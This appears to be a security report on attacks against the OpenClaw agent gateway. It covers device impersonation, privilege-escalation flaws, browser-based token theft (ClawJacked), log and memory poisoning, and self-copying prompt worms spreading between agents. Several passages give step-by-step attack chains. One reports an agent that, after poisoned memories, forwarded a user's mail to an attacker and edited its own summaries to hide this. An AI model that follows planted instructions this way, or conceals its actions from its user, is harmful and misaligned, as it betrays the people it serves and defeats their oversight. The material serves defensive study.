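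In CVE-2026-32001, the gateway checked the shared secret but mistakenly let a client that had it skip the device identity check in any role, including as a node. OSV's *GHSA-rv2q-f2h5-6xmg* (2026) explains that the attacker could then send the gateway events, as a real phone does. Two kinds of event, a request to the agent and a voice transcript, could start the agent working. The fix requires every node to prove its device identity, even if it has the secret.

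The medium rating seems reasonable because OpenClaw already treats anyone who holds the secret as a trusted operator. *CVE-2026-32001 Detail* (2026), in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists VulnCheck's score of 5.3 and no separate score from NIST.

CVE-2026-32057 affected gateways behind a trusted proxy, a server that signs users in and passes their identity to the gateway. These gateways let the control page connect without a device identity and recognised it by the name the client gave itself. GCVE's *GHSA-VVGP-4C28-M3JM* (2026) describes how a node could send the same name, skip pairing and use the events meant for paired nodes. The attacker still had to get past the proxy's login.

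The developers fixed this by requiring the operator role as well as the name. A client can still claim to be the control page, but a node no longer gains anything by it. NVD's *CVE-2026-32057 Detail* (2026) lists a score of 6.0 (medium), while *CVE-2026-32057* from CERT.hr, Croatia's computer emergency team, gives 7.1, which CVSS counts as high.

GHSA-r65x-2hqr-j5hf (CVE-2026-32014) involved a device that the operator had approved. OpenClaw can allow different commands on different platforms, such as by denying a phone commands meant for a desktop computer. According to GCVE's *GHSA-R65X-2HQR-J5HF* (2026), a paired device could reconnect and declare a different platform, and the gateway would apply the new platform's limits.

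The signature didn't cover the platform at the time, so the developers added it. That change alone wouldn't have stopped a dishonest device, which can sign a false statement with its own private key. More importantly, the gateway now stores the platform from the original pairing and rejects a connection that declares a different one. A device must pair again to change its platform.

OSV's *CVE-2026-32014* (2026) and VulnCheck's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.2.26* both rate this flaw as high severity, scoring it 8.0 and 8.6 respectively under different versions of CVSS. Both scores may overstate the harm for a deployment like Ruth's, because a node's commands run on the node itself. The attacker mainly gains the ability to receive more kinds of request on a device they already control.

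### What a false node can do that a message sender can't

A message sender can give the agent only text and attachments, and OpenClaw records the account that sent them. A node can also report events, answer the agent's requests and carry out commands.

Suppose an attacker has passed off a false phone as Ruth's. The phone could send a voice transcript in which Ruth seems to ask for the project folder to be sent to a new address. If the gateway treats the transcript as speech from her own device, the attacker doesn't need to disguise an instruction or make the model disobey anyone.

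The false phone could also answer the agent's questions with invented data. If a client's email gave new bank details, Ruth might ask the agent to check whether the client had confirmed them by text message. The false phone could return a confirmation that the client never sent. Defences against prompt injection wouldn't help, because the reply contains a false claim rather than an instruction.

Commands meant for the real phone could also go to the false one. The attacker would see their contents, such as the text of a message to a client, and could report that the phone had sent the message when it hadn't. To replace the real phone completely, the attacker would need its key and token. Getting Ruth to approve a second device that looks like hers might be easier. OpenClaw's command-line tool accepts a node's name in place of its ID, so two devices with the same name should make her suspicious.

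A computer connected as a node can publish complete SKILL.md files, which the gateway includes among the agent's skills while the computer stays connected. An attacker with a false node could give the agent the same kind of instructions as a malicious skill developer, without having to publish anything on ClawHub or get past its scanners. Nodes can also publish tools. The gateway trusts a paired node's descriptions of its tools, but it filters out tools that rely on commands nobody has approved. Operators who don't need these features can turn both off.

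Since version 2026.3.31, OpenClaw has restricted what node events can trigger, so that they don't give a node access to tools on the gateway's computer beyond the node's own permissions. This limits the damage from false events, but a node can still send false data. The handshake also doesn't stop a thief who has Ruth's unlocked phone, which holds the genuine key.

### Permissions that nobody approved

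An operator connection is more valuable to an attacker than a node connection. It can give access to chats, stored sessions, nodes and approvals, among other things, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol*. Attackers who had some access therefore looked for ways to get more.

In some cases a client could choose its own permissions. OSV's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j* (2026) describes a client that had the shared secret, attached an unpaired device and requested full administrator access. Averlon's *GHSA-rqpp-rjj8-7wv8* describes a similar flaw in connections that used the shared secret without a device, which lasted until version 2026.3.12. OSV's *GHSA-48vw-m3qc-wr99* (2026) describes a related flaw in the control page when it ran behind a trusted proxy. The developers fixed it in version 2026.3.22, about a month after they had stopped nodes from using the control page's name.

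The ratings for the first two flaws are hard to reconcile, because both flaws let a holder of the shared secret become an administrator. OSV rates the one with the unpaired device 5.3 out of 10, and Averlon rates the one without a device 10. How serious they seem depends on what the secret is meant to allow. They add little harm if the holder is already a trusted operator, as OpenClaw maintains, but they are a complete failure if a client with the secret is supposed to have limited permissions.

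People with a legitimate but limited role could exploit other flaws. Suppose Ruth lets her office manager approve new phones, which requires the pairing permission but not full administration. In versions up to 2026.3.8, the manager could ask the gateway to renew the token for Ruth's laptop. The gateway checked that the laptop was allowed to have administrator rights, but not that the manager was. Corgea's *OpenClaw* rates this flaw 9.9 because the manager could use the new token to change which commands a connected computer would accept, and then run code on it. Since version 2026.3.11, nobody can create a token with more permissions than they hold.

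The approval step had the same weakness. The manager could connect another device, request administrator rights for it and approve the request. OSV's *CVE-2026-35639* (2026) records a fix in version 2026.3.22. But operators can also approve devices with a chat command, which didn't pass the person's permissions to the main approval code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026) describes this as having "reopened" the flaw, which the developers closed again in 2026.3.28. As with the sender checks in OpenClaw's channels, a correct rule in one place left a second route to the same action unprotected.

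Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026) lists the chat command's flaw at 8.6, its score on the day of publication, while OSV's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026) now lists it at 9.4. The higher score also counts harm to other systems, which makes sense for a gateway that can run commands on connected computers.

OpenClaw fixed token renewal again in version 2026.4.8. Before then, renewal could produce a token for a role that nobody had approved for the device, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-42422* (2026). A less serious flaw, fixed in 2026.5.12, let someone reuse a setup token before approval to request broader permissions. *CVE-2026-53862* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, scores that flaw 2.3 under CVSS 4.0 and 4.2 under the older version of CVSS.

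The current rules are much stricter. Someone without administrator rights can renew or revoke only the operator token for their own device. Approving a node that can run programs requires administrator rights as well as the pairing permission. Ruth's office manager could therefore still approve access to a phone's camera, but not to a computer's command line.

### False gateways and certificate pinning

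The phone's signature proves its identity to the gateway, but the phone must also verify the gateway's identity. If it connects to an attacker's server instead, it may send that server its credentials, and the server can send it commands. This could be especially serious for a computer connected as a node, because OpenClaw's default settings let the gateway run programs on it without asking for approval.

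The usual protection is TLS, the encryption behind secure websites. A server presents a certificate, and the client checks that a recognised authority issued it. People who run a gateway at home or in a small office often make their own certificate, which no authority has checked. With certificate pinning, the client instead stores the fingerprint of the gateway's certificate and refuses to connect if it sees a different one. An attacker can copy the gateway's name and address, but can't use its certificate without the matching private key.

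Pinning the gateway's certificate is still necessary when the phone signs the nonce, because the fields that OpenClaw lists for the signature don't include the gateway's identity. In principle, an attacker between the phone and the real gateway could pass the gateway's nonce to the phone and pass the signed answer back, and the signature would be fresh and valid. Pinning would stop this attack because the phone would reject the attacker's certificate before signing anything.

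A pinned certificate fingerprint is useful only if an attacker can't replace it. OpenClaw's apps can find a gateway by listening for announcements on the local network, much as a laptop finds a printer, and anyone on the network can send one. NVD's *CVE-2026-26327 Detail* describes versions of the iPhone and Android apps that let the fingerprint in an announcement replace the stored one. An attacker on the office Wi-Fi could announce a false gateway along with the fingerprint of that gateway's certificate, and the certificate would pass the app's check. The app might then send the real gateway's token or password to the attacker.

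This flaw scored 7.1, although few people were exposed to it because the phone apps were still early test versions. Since version 2026.2.14, an announcement can't replace a stored pin. When a phone app first connects to a gateway, it shows the fingerprint and asks the user to confirm it. Ruth would have to compare it with the one on the office computer, because someone who always taps "yes" would also accept an attacker's certificate. A setup link is more convenient because it can carry the correct fingerprint to the new device.

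Pinning doesn't protect connections that don't use TLS. Until version 2026.4.2, the Android app accepted unencrypted connections to gateways on other computers. OSV's *GHSA-83f3-hh45-vfw9* (2026) explains that a forged announcement or setup code could therefore lead the app to send its stored credentials unencrypted. The app now requires TLS for these connections.

The command-line setup could also save the address of a gateway it had found on the network without first asking whether the user trusted it, according to GitLab's *GHSA-3cw3-5vxw-g2h3* (2026). OSV's *GHSA-9f4w-67g7-mqwv* describes a related flaw in which an address the user had just declined could stay filled in at the next prompt, where pressing Enter would accept it. The maintainers rated this flaw medium severity because the user still had to accept the address, and fixed it in version 2026.3.31.

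An agent can also connect to a false gateway. Suwansathit and colleagues trace an attack that combined three flaws, none of them rated critical.

1. One of the agent's tools let the model choose a gateway address. An attacker who could influence the model, for example through a webpage, could get it to name the attacker's server.
2. OpenClaw connected to that server and sent its gateway token during the handshake. The attacker only had to record it.
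3. If the attacker could reach the real gateway, the token let them connect as an operator. They could then change a connected computer's list of approved programs so that it would run the attacker's command.

Pinning the real gateway's certificate would have helped only if OpenClaw had applied the same pin to the address the model supplied. The developers instead limited the tool to addresses on the same computer and the remote gateway in the operator's configuration. They also stopped operators from changing a node's list of approved programs through the general route for sending commands. OpenClaw's current documentation again lists that operation among the commands a node can offer, but only an administrator can approve a node that offers it.

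## Attackers who reach the gateway through a browser or an open port

An impostor device needs a network path to the gateway. Operators can block direct connections from outsiders by having the gateway accept connections only from its own computer, but the operator's web browser may run on the same computer, and it runs code from every website the operator visits.

### How a webpage connects to a local program

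*Local network access*, a page on MDN, a reference site for web developers, divides network addresses into three kinds. A public address leads to the same machine from anywhere on the internet. A local address works only within one network, such as an office's. A loopback address, usually written "localhost", leads back to the computer that uses it.

When Ruth opens an attacker's webpage on the office desktop, her browser downloads the page's script and runs it there. If the script connects to localhost, it reaches programs on the desktop, not on the attacker's server. A connection from the script to her gateway therefore comes from the gateway's own computer.

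A browser's same-origin policy stops one site's page from freely reading data from another site or from a local program. The security company depthfirst explains in *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) that browsers don't apply this policy to WebSockets. Instead, the browser adds an Origin header naming the site that opened the connection, and the receiving program has to decide whether to accept it. The company found that OpenClaw's gateway accepted connections from any site.

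Ruth opens the page herself, and its script connects directly to the gateway. The model doesn't have to read the page, so even a model that resists every prompt injection would not help.

### The ClawJacked attack

Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026), published on 26 February, describes an attack, known as ClawJacked, that could let any website take over an agent in this way. Suppose Ruth has protected her gateway with a password she chose, and she visits a malicious page on the office desktop.

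1. The page's script opens a WebSocket connection to the gateway on localhost. Ruth sees nothing unusual.
2. The script guesses the password. The gateway limits how often other computers can guess, but local connections are exempt, and it doesn't log their failed attempts. Oasis Security's researchers made hundreds of guesses a second.
3. Once it has the password, the script registers as a new device. The gateway approves the device without asking Ruth because the connection is local.
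4. The script now has administrator permissions. It can send the agent messages and read the answers, copy the gateway's configuration, list the connected devices and read the logs.

The researchers tested the attack chain from a browser on an unrelated website as far as a conversation with the agent. They say an attacker could then ask the agent for private messages or run commands on connected computers.

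The exemptions made sense for OpenClaw's own command-line tool and Mac app, which also connect locally. The mistake was assuming that only the operator's own programs would connect that way.

OpenClaw's maintainers rated the flaw high severity and released a fix, version 2026.2.25, within 24 hours of the report. According to the news site Cyberwarzone, the fix restricted the trust given to WebSocket connections and ended silent approval for local ones. OpenClaw still silently approves devices on the same computer by default, so the fix probably ended silent approval only for browser connections.

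### Guessing a password and guessing a token

The gateway's shared secret can be a password or a long random token. Oasis Security doesn't give an exact guessing rate, so suppose it is 500 a second. A list of 10,000 common passwords then takes 20 seconds:

10,000 ÷ 500 = 20 seconds

A random 128-bit token has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸:

2¹²⁸ ÷ 500 ≈ 6.8 × 10³⁵ seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁸ years

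| Secret | Possibilities | Time to try them all at 500 a second |
|---|---|---|
| A password on a list of common ones | 10,000 | 20 seconds |
| A password in a large dictionary | 1 million | 33 minutes |
| Eight random lower-case letters | 209 billion | 13 years |
| A random 128-bit token | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2 × 10²⁸ years |

On average, an attacker finds the secret in half that time, but this makes no practical difference for the token. Even with a billion times as many guesses a second, guessing it would still take about 2 × 10¹⁹ years. People rarely choose eight letters at random, so most passwords they have to remember belong nearer the top of the table.

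The script can guess only while the page is open. Ruth might well leave a tab open for 33 minutes, but a limit on failed attempts would make even the short list impractical, because 10,000 passwords would take about 33 hours at five guesses a minute.

### A crafted link that stole the token

A long token doesn't protect the gateway if an attacker can steal it. In CVE-2026-25253, which depthfirst published on 1 February 2026, the gateway's control page accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it, immediately connected to that address and sent the stored token. An attacker could therefore write a link that opened the victim's real control page and made it send the token to the attacker's server.

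Even with the token, an attacker couldn't reach a gateway from outside if it listened only on localhost. The researcher at depthfirst got around this by using the victim's browser a second time.

1. The victim visits the attacker's webpage.
2. The page's script opens the crafted link in a background window. The control page connects to the attacker's server and sends it the token.
3. The script on the attacker's page opens a WebSocket connection to the real gateway on localhost and logs in with the stolen token.
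4. The token carries administrator rights, so the script turns off approval prompts and moves command execution from the sandbox to the host computer.
5. The script sends a command, which runs on the host.

The whole sequence takes milliseconds, and the victim doesn't have to type or approve anything. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) confirms that the flaw affected gateways listening only on loopback, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) lists a score of 8.8 out of 10.

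Ruth has neither approval prompts nor a sandbox, so the attacker could skip step 4. For a more careful operator, step 4 is the most worrying part, because anyone with the token could turn off the sandbox through the gateway's ordinary controls, without exploiting a flaw in the sandbox.

OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29 by making the control page ask for confirmation before it connects to a new gateway address, which stopped the theft in step 2. In its account of the patch, depthfirst mentions no change to step 3. Four weeks later, Oasis Security's researchers could still connect to the gateway from an unrelated website and needed only another way to get the secret.

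### The same weakness in Claude Code and NemoClaw

Anthropic's Claude Code had a similar flaw in 2025. Its extensions for code editors ran a small WebSocket server on localhost so that the editor and the command-line tool could communicate. Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) explains that this server had no authentication. Its port varied, but a webpage's script could try ports in turn until it found the server.

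The script could then read files on the programmer's computer. Datadog Security Labs also lists code execution among the effects, but according to Debian's *CVE-2025-52882*, this was possible only if the user had a Jupyter notebook open (a document that mixes text with runnable code) and accepted a malicious prompt. This flaw and OpenClaw's CVE-2026-25253 both score 8.8, although an attacker could do much more with the OpenClaw flaw.

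Anthropic fixed the VS Code extension in version 1.0.24, in June 2025. The extension now stores a token in a file on the computer, and the command-line tool has to present that token when it connects. A webpage can't read the file.

Attackers can also target a local model server. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents* (Waqas, August 2026) reports a network configuration flaw in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's security layer for OpenClaw. The flaw let websites reach Ollama, a program that runs language models on the user's computer, and change the templates it uses to prepare text for a model. An attacker could use this access to plant lasting instructions in the agent.

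### What browsers now block

Browsers have begun to close this route. Since version 147, released on 7 April 2026, Chrome has asked users for permission before a website can open a WebSocket to a local address, according to Google's *Chrome 147* (2026). QZ Tray, a program that websites connect to locally, quotes the prompt users see, in which the site asks to "Access other apps and services on this device".

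| Browser | Protection for local WebSocket connections |
|---|---|
| Chrome | Permission prompt since version 147 (April 2026) |
| Firefox | Permission prompt since version 154 (August 2026) |
| Safari | Still in development in July 2026 |

Firefox 153 had already turned on the wider protection for local addresses by default on desktop computers, according to CyberInsider. *Firefox 154.0 is out with improved protections, local backups and translations* (Brinkmann, 2026) describes the extension to WebSockets. WebKit, Safari's engine, had no permission prompt yet, according to a July entry in its bug tracker, *Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident permission stub* (Gower, 2026). Chrome's protection doesn't cover WebView, the component that Android apps use to display webpages, according to *Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2026).

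On a current version of Chrome or Firefox, the ClawJacked script would need Ruth's permission before making its first guess, and she might give it. For a master's thesis, *Local Network Access Standard*, van Ieperen (2026) visited 45,000 websites automatically and found many requests to local addresses, mostly from bot detection, developers' mistakes and attempts to contact a site's own app. If harmless sites often trigger the permission prompt, people may get used to accepting it.

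The prompt would also stop only part of the crafted-link attack. Chrome doesn't restrict a page from opening a local address in a full window, and van Ieperen explains that a local page needs no permission to contact a public server. On an old version of OpenClaw, the control page could still open and send the token to the attacker. Chrome would ask for permission only when the attacker's page tried to use the token on the local gateway. If the gateway was also reachable from the internet, the attacker could log in directly without the browser.

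### Gateways exposed to the internet

Some operators make the gateway's port public so they can use the agent from elsewhere. On 25 January 2026, MITRE recorded a case in which a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces on the public internet. The researcher could read credentials for connected applications from the configuration file. The researcher also got root access (full control) in the agent's container by giving the agent instructions in the chat window. The researcher didn't need a malicious website or an injection hidden in a document.

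Several companies have since counted exposed gateways. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* searched for the title of the control page. SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, also began with a title search. According to Techzine, that search found 24,034 instances, and the count kept rising during the study. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives a later total, and *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) gives a much higher one. In March, the blog post *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) also used Censys data, this time with a search that identifies the software from its responses.

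| Date in 2026 | Source of the data | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Title of the control page | 21,639 instances |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard | Title search, then continued scanning | 40,214 instances at 28,663 addresses |
| 12 February | SecurityScorecard | Continued scanning | More than 135,000 instances |
| 31 March | Censys, searched by CyberDesserts | Software identified from its responses, on four ports | 63,070 instances |

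CyberDesserts compares the last two rows and concludes that exposure fell by about 53%. That is plausible, since operators had read many warnings by then, but the figures come from two companies that each used their own scanner. Comparing only the two Censys figures would suggest that exposure tripled, which is just as uncertain because the search changed between them. The counts show that tens of thousands of gateways were visible, but not whether exposure rose or fell.

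An attacker who finds an open port may still be unable to use the agent. Most of the instances Censys saw displayed a page but required a token, which a stranger would have to guess, steal or bypass through a flaw. SecurityScorecard judged 63% of the deployments it observed to be vulnerable, and Techzine reports that most were running old versions. Attackers can't always exploit an old version directly. CVE-2026-25253, for example, also requires the operator to visit a malicious page or follow a link.

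The sources disagree about whether operators exposed these gateways deliberately. SecurityScorecard says OpenClaw listens on all network interfaces by default, whereas Censys and Oasis Security say it listens only on localhost by default. Different versions or installation methods might explain the disagreement. Ruth can check her gateway's setting. For remote access, OpenClaw recommends an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that lets her reach the gateway without making its port public.

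People look for open gateways. CyberDesserts reports that on 31 March the monitoring service GreyNoise saw 9,993 IP addresses probing OpenClaw's usual port and classified 3,282 of them as malicious. Other programs use that port too, so not all of these probes were aimed at OpenClaw.

### Instructions planted in the gateway's logs

An attacker who can reach the port but can't log in could once still leave text for the model. Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) describes how its researchers noticed this while their own agent was reading its logs to fix a set-up problem. When a connection closed before the handshake finished, the gateway logged two of its headers, Origin and User-Agent, exactly as the client had sent them. (User-Agent normally names the client's software.)

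A browser fills in the Origin header itself, so a gateway can use it to recognise a malicious website. But someone who connects with their own program can write anything there. Eye Security's researchers could send almost 14,800 characters, enough for several pages of instructions, without a password or token. The text would stay in the log, where the agent could read it when the operator asked it to investigate a problem.

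The researchers tried to make their text look like part of the log, followed by a new entry. Their agent noticed the injection, warned them and did not follow it. They could not reliably get any other result, so they had found a way to deliver instructions to the agent but not a way to take it over.

Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22438 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) lists a low severity score of 3.1. That seems reasonable, because the attack needs a reachable gateway, an operator who asks the agent to read the logs, and a model that follows instructions it finds there. Version 2026.2.13 cleans and shortens the headers before the gateway logs them. Eye Security also recommends keeping raw logs away from agents, though its researchers had found their own agent consistently good at using those logs to diagnose their configuration mistakes.

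## How an attack spreads from one entry point to others and persists

An attacker can plant text in the gateway's log through a network port. If the agent later reads the log, the text enters the model's context window, where it may lead the agent to run a command or reveal a password. Many attacks on agents spread this way, with each step giving the attacker the access needed for the next.

### Six stages of an attack

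Suwansathit and colleagues divide an attack on an agent like OpenClaw into six stages. They took five from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of methods used against ordinary computer systems, and added a sixth, context manipulation.

| Stage | What the attacker achieves | Example with Ruth's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile material gets into the system | A stranger's email arrives in the practice's mailbox |
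| Context manipulation | The text changes what the model tries to do | The model treats a request in the email as part of its job |
| Execution | The agent makes a tool call it would not otherwise have made | It opens OpenClaw's configuration file |
| Credential access | The attacker gets a password, key or token | It sends the gateway's token to the stranger |
| Privilege escalation | The attacker gains wider permissions | The stranger logs in as an operator and changes the settings |
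| Impact | The attacker reaches the goal | The stranger copies the practice's drawings |

An attacker can skip stages. Someone who only wants the drawings could ask the agent to email them, without stealing a token.

Suwansathit and colleagues argue that context manipulation has no counterpart in ordinary intrusions, because the attacker neither runs code nor gets past a check. ATT&CK has no stage for it, but the idea is less new than they suggest. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) uses a seven-stage model that doesn't give context manipulation its own stage. It counts getting text into the context window as initial access, and getting the model to break its rules as privilege escalation. It also traces prompt injection to the same root cause as attacks on databases, scripts and command lines, although the older attacks have more predictable results.

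Fraud against people is an even closer counterpart. Someone who poses as a supplier on the phone also gets Ruth's office manager to misuse legitimate access, without running any code. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue already has entries for prompt injection and for poisoning an agent's memory. The extra stage is still useful because a policy check examines only the permitted tool call, not the text that led to it.

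### What each link in the false-gateway chain contributed

The attack in which an agent connects to a false gateway includes most of these stages. Suwansathit and colleagues reconstructed it from OpenClaw's code changes, not from a real attack.

The first flaw, in the code for outgoing messages, let an attacker choose the gateway address. The second was the same flaw in the agent's own gateway tool, and it let an attacker who could influence the model steal a token. The third let an attacker with that token control a connected computer's list of approved programs.

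A severity rating for one flaw does not cover what an attacker could do with all three. The first two are so closely related that the study's references list them under a single advisory.

Suwansathit and colleagues call the result unauthenticated code execution, meaning the attacker needs no password or token at the start. The attacker still has to get text to the model, have the model act on it, and find a network path to the real gateway.

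On Ruth's settings, an injected model can run commands directly on the office desktop, as with the HiddenLayer webpage, so an attacker wouldn't need the chain to take over the machine. The chain is a greater threat to an operator who requires approval for commands, because it lets the attacker rewrite the approvals.

The study also argues that fixing one layer at a time does little against attacks that combine layers. Here, though, either restricting the tool's address or protecting the approval list would have stopped this attack. The argument is stronger for attack chains that nobody has found yet, because OpenClaw had no single check that covered both the tool call at the beginning and the command at the end.

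### How hostile text becomes the agent's own notes

A context window lasts only for one run or conversation, so agents save notes to use later. OpenClaw keeps daily memory files, which it loads when the user starts a new session. An optional feature called dreaming periodically copies recurring facts from these files into MEMORY.md, which the agent reads in every run, including scheduled jobs. A note may include a claim from a stranger's email but leave out who sent it. When the agent reads the note a week later, the claim looks like something it already knew.

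Walsh, who works at the security company IronCore Labs, used this to take over a test mailbox in April 2026. *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering*, published in August, describes the test. The agent used ChatGPT 5.4 and summarised new mail in a Yahoo account every hour.

Walsh first tried a dozen kinds of direct attack by email. All of them failed, and the model often warned the user about them. OpenClaw had also improved its boundary markers since HiddenLayer's test in February by adding a random identifier to each. But Walsh noticed that the agent was copying claims from the rejected emails into its daily memory without the warnings.

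1. Over several days, Walsh sent emails claiming that the attacker's address was the user's other account. Further emails called it an "internal" address, because OpenClaw tells scheduled jobs not to message external recipients themselves.
2. The agent saved these claims. Walsh rarely needed more than four emails to establish a fact, provided they were spaced out. In one case the agent updated MEMORY.md and another permanent file after the third email, without waiting for dreaming.
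3. Walsh then wrote from the attacker's address and openly asked for new mail to be forwarded.
4. The agent changed the script behind the hourly summary so that it forwarded the mail. It also changed its own instructions so that the summaries left out the attacker's emails.

From then on, the attacker received a copy of every new email, and the agent never told the user.

Walsh gives no overall success rate. The agent's first attempts to forward mail failed, and Walsh worked out the exact command to send by reading the agent's logs, which a stranger would not have. A real attacker could instead practise on their own copy of OpenClaw. The user would have seen the early emails in the hourly summaries, but deleting those emails would not have removed the claims from the agent's memory.

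Part of this attack is hard to train against because a sentence like "this is my other address" is a factual claim that only the user knows is false. The last email was an ordinary instruction, though, and the agent would have had less reason to obey it without the false memory.

Others had poisoned agents' memories before Walsh, who believes the attack is new. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* demonstrated such an attack on Amazon's Bedrock Agent, and Brodt and colleagues list a 2024 demonstration on ChatGPT. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* describes another, MemoryTrap, which reached Claude Code's memory before a fix. Walsh seems to have added the use of repeated claims to make the model rely on an email's content as fact when it would otherwise treat the email as unreliable.

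### Measuring how often memory poisoning works

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured the steps of a memory attack separately with six models. They put a reusable attack text into documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, and checked whether the model saved a false memory about the user. They then tested planted memories in new conversations, without the original document, to see whether the system retrieved them and the model acted on them.

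The table covers 200 false memories meant to change what an agent does, such as where it uploads files. In these tests, the model itself selected what to save.

| Model | Saved the false memory | Acted on it once retrieved, in a related task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 89% |
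| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 60% |

Sonnet 4.6 usually refused to save bad memories, but it acted on most of those the researchers planted. An operator therefore can't rely on a model to reject a bad memory that is already stored.

The system retrieved the false memory in at least 94% of related tasks and at most 18% of unrelated ones. The full attack, from document to harmful action, succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones. An attacker who wants to redirect Ruth's invoices would therefore do best with a false memory about invoices.

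Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked on each. They chose attacks that had already succeeded, so the result confirms that the problem exists in real products but does not measure how often attacks succeed in general.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) planted one hostile tool result and followed it through five memory systems as GPT-5.6 Luna carried out later tasks. With a simple attack text, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 8% to 21% of later tasks in the same area of work, depending on the memory system. Refining the text for each system raised this to between 9% and 46%. A memory that already contains a lot of ordinary material is harder to poison.

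The researchers also ran longer sequences of mixed tasks. When they first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, the attack worked in only 0% to 5% of later tasks, but it still worked at least once in 45% of runs with the most vulnerable system.

Yang and colleagues also found that an agent acting on a false memory may save a note of what it did, and that this note becomes a second poisoned memory that looks like an established practice. This happened in all five systems. Even if Ruth found and deleted the original note, later notes based on it could still mislead the agent.

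### Between sessions and users

OpenClaw's sessions share memory files, so a false claim in a stranger's email could affect what Ruth's agent later tells an employee in Slack. The stranger would not need to join the Slack workspace.

An agent in one session can also send a message directly to another session. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a flaw in how OpenClaw stored these messages. It saved each one as the user's, with nothing to show that the user hadn't written it, because model providers expect a conversation to alternate between a user and an assistant. An attacker who influenced the run that sorts Ruth's mail could have made it send an instruction to her main session, which would have treated the instruction as hers.

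OpenClaw's developers kept the user label on messages from other sessions for compatibility and added a separate record of their origin. OpenClaw now puts a short note before each of these messages in the model's input, and the code that builds session memories skips these messages.

*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that poisoned memories changed between 55% and 67% of responses. Poisoned memories from other agents or tools consistently did more damage than those from user input.

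### Text that copies itself from agent to agent

A computer worm is a program that spreads copies of itself to other machines. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a worm for OpenClaw that consists largely of written instructions. An infected agent gets another agent to add the instructions to AGENTS.md, a file that goes into the system prompt at the start of every session. The second agent then runs the attacker's command each time a session starts and passes the instructions on to other agents in its channels.

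The researchers ran 2,250 trials on an isolated network with an unmodified version of OpenClaw from March 2026. In each trial, an infected agent had up to three attempts of up to eight conversational turns each. The whole cycle succeeded in 63% of trials, ranging from 40% with Kimi K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax M2.5. Recommending a malicious skill worked best, at 82%, compared with 55% for sending the instructions directly and 51% for sharing a webpage.

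Once the instructions were in AGENTS.md, they survived five restarts in all 90 follow-up trials. In a separate test of up to five hops between agents, the average chain was 4.8 hops with skills and 3.0 with direct messages. The direct-message chains were shorter because the models reworded the text and made it vaguer. Some agents refused to run the harmful command but still passed on the instructions, so an agent could spread the worm without showing any other sign of infection.

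Zhang and colleagues project that the worm could infect most of a network of 40,000 agents within seven or eight rounds of contact. The projection assumes that every agent meets five others in each round and that all are equally easy to infect, but nobody has observed a network like that. The trials also did not test any models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, did test such models, using a simplified agent modelled on OpenClaw. An agent that saved the self-copying text in SOUL.md, the file that describes its identity and goals, infected the next agent 55% of the time. The rate was 17% when the agent saved the text in another file, mostly because it then didn't mention the text to the next agent it met. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely, while GPT-5.4 was about as vulnerable as the smaller Claude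 Haiku 4.5. A short warning in the system prompt stopped almost all spread.

The researchers then tried to spread the text through posts on a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. This failed, partly because the agents trusted posts less than direct messages and partly because the text was hard to notice among the other posts. A version that also used an ordinary malicious script had moderate success with one model. On the real Moltbook, Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts at this kind of spread, but none was very successful.

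The contrast with *AgentWorm* is unsurprising, because an infected agent in that experiment could interact with another agent for up to 24 turns, while an agent may read a post in a busy feed only once. Private work channels, where instructions from colleagues are normal, are probably closer to the *AgentWorm* experiment than Moltbook is.

Using different agent products doesn't necessarily stop a worm from spreading. Zhang and colleagues had similar success with a version adapted for another agent, Hermes. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes software that searches agents' source code to find which files' contents reach the model. This could help an attacker adapt a worm to each product.

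### Which steps attackers have used

Much of the evidence about multi-stage attacks comes from researchers. Brodt and colleagues review 36 incidents and studies and find that at least 21 involve four or more of the seven attack stages they define. Many of these are demonstrations on real products, so they show what was possible but not what criminals did.

Some evidence of memory poisoning comes from outside the laboratory. Automation Switch summarises a February 2026 Microsoft report on attempts to plant recommendations in assistants' memories for profit. It lists ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot among the affected products. Microsoft could no longer reproduce some of the reported behaviour after adding defences.

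| Step | Real attacks | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Getting hostile text to a model and having it act | The Morse code message to Grok; probably the Cline issue title | Demonstrated many times |
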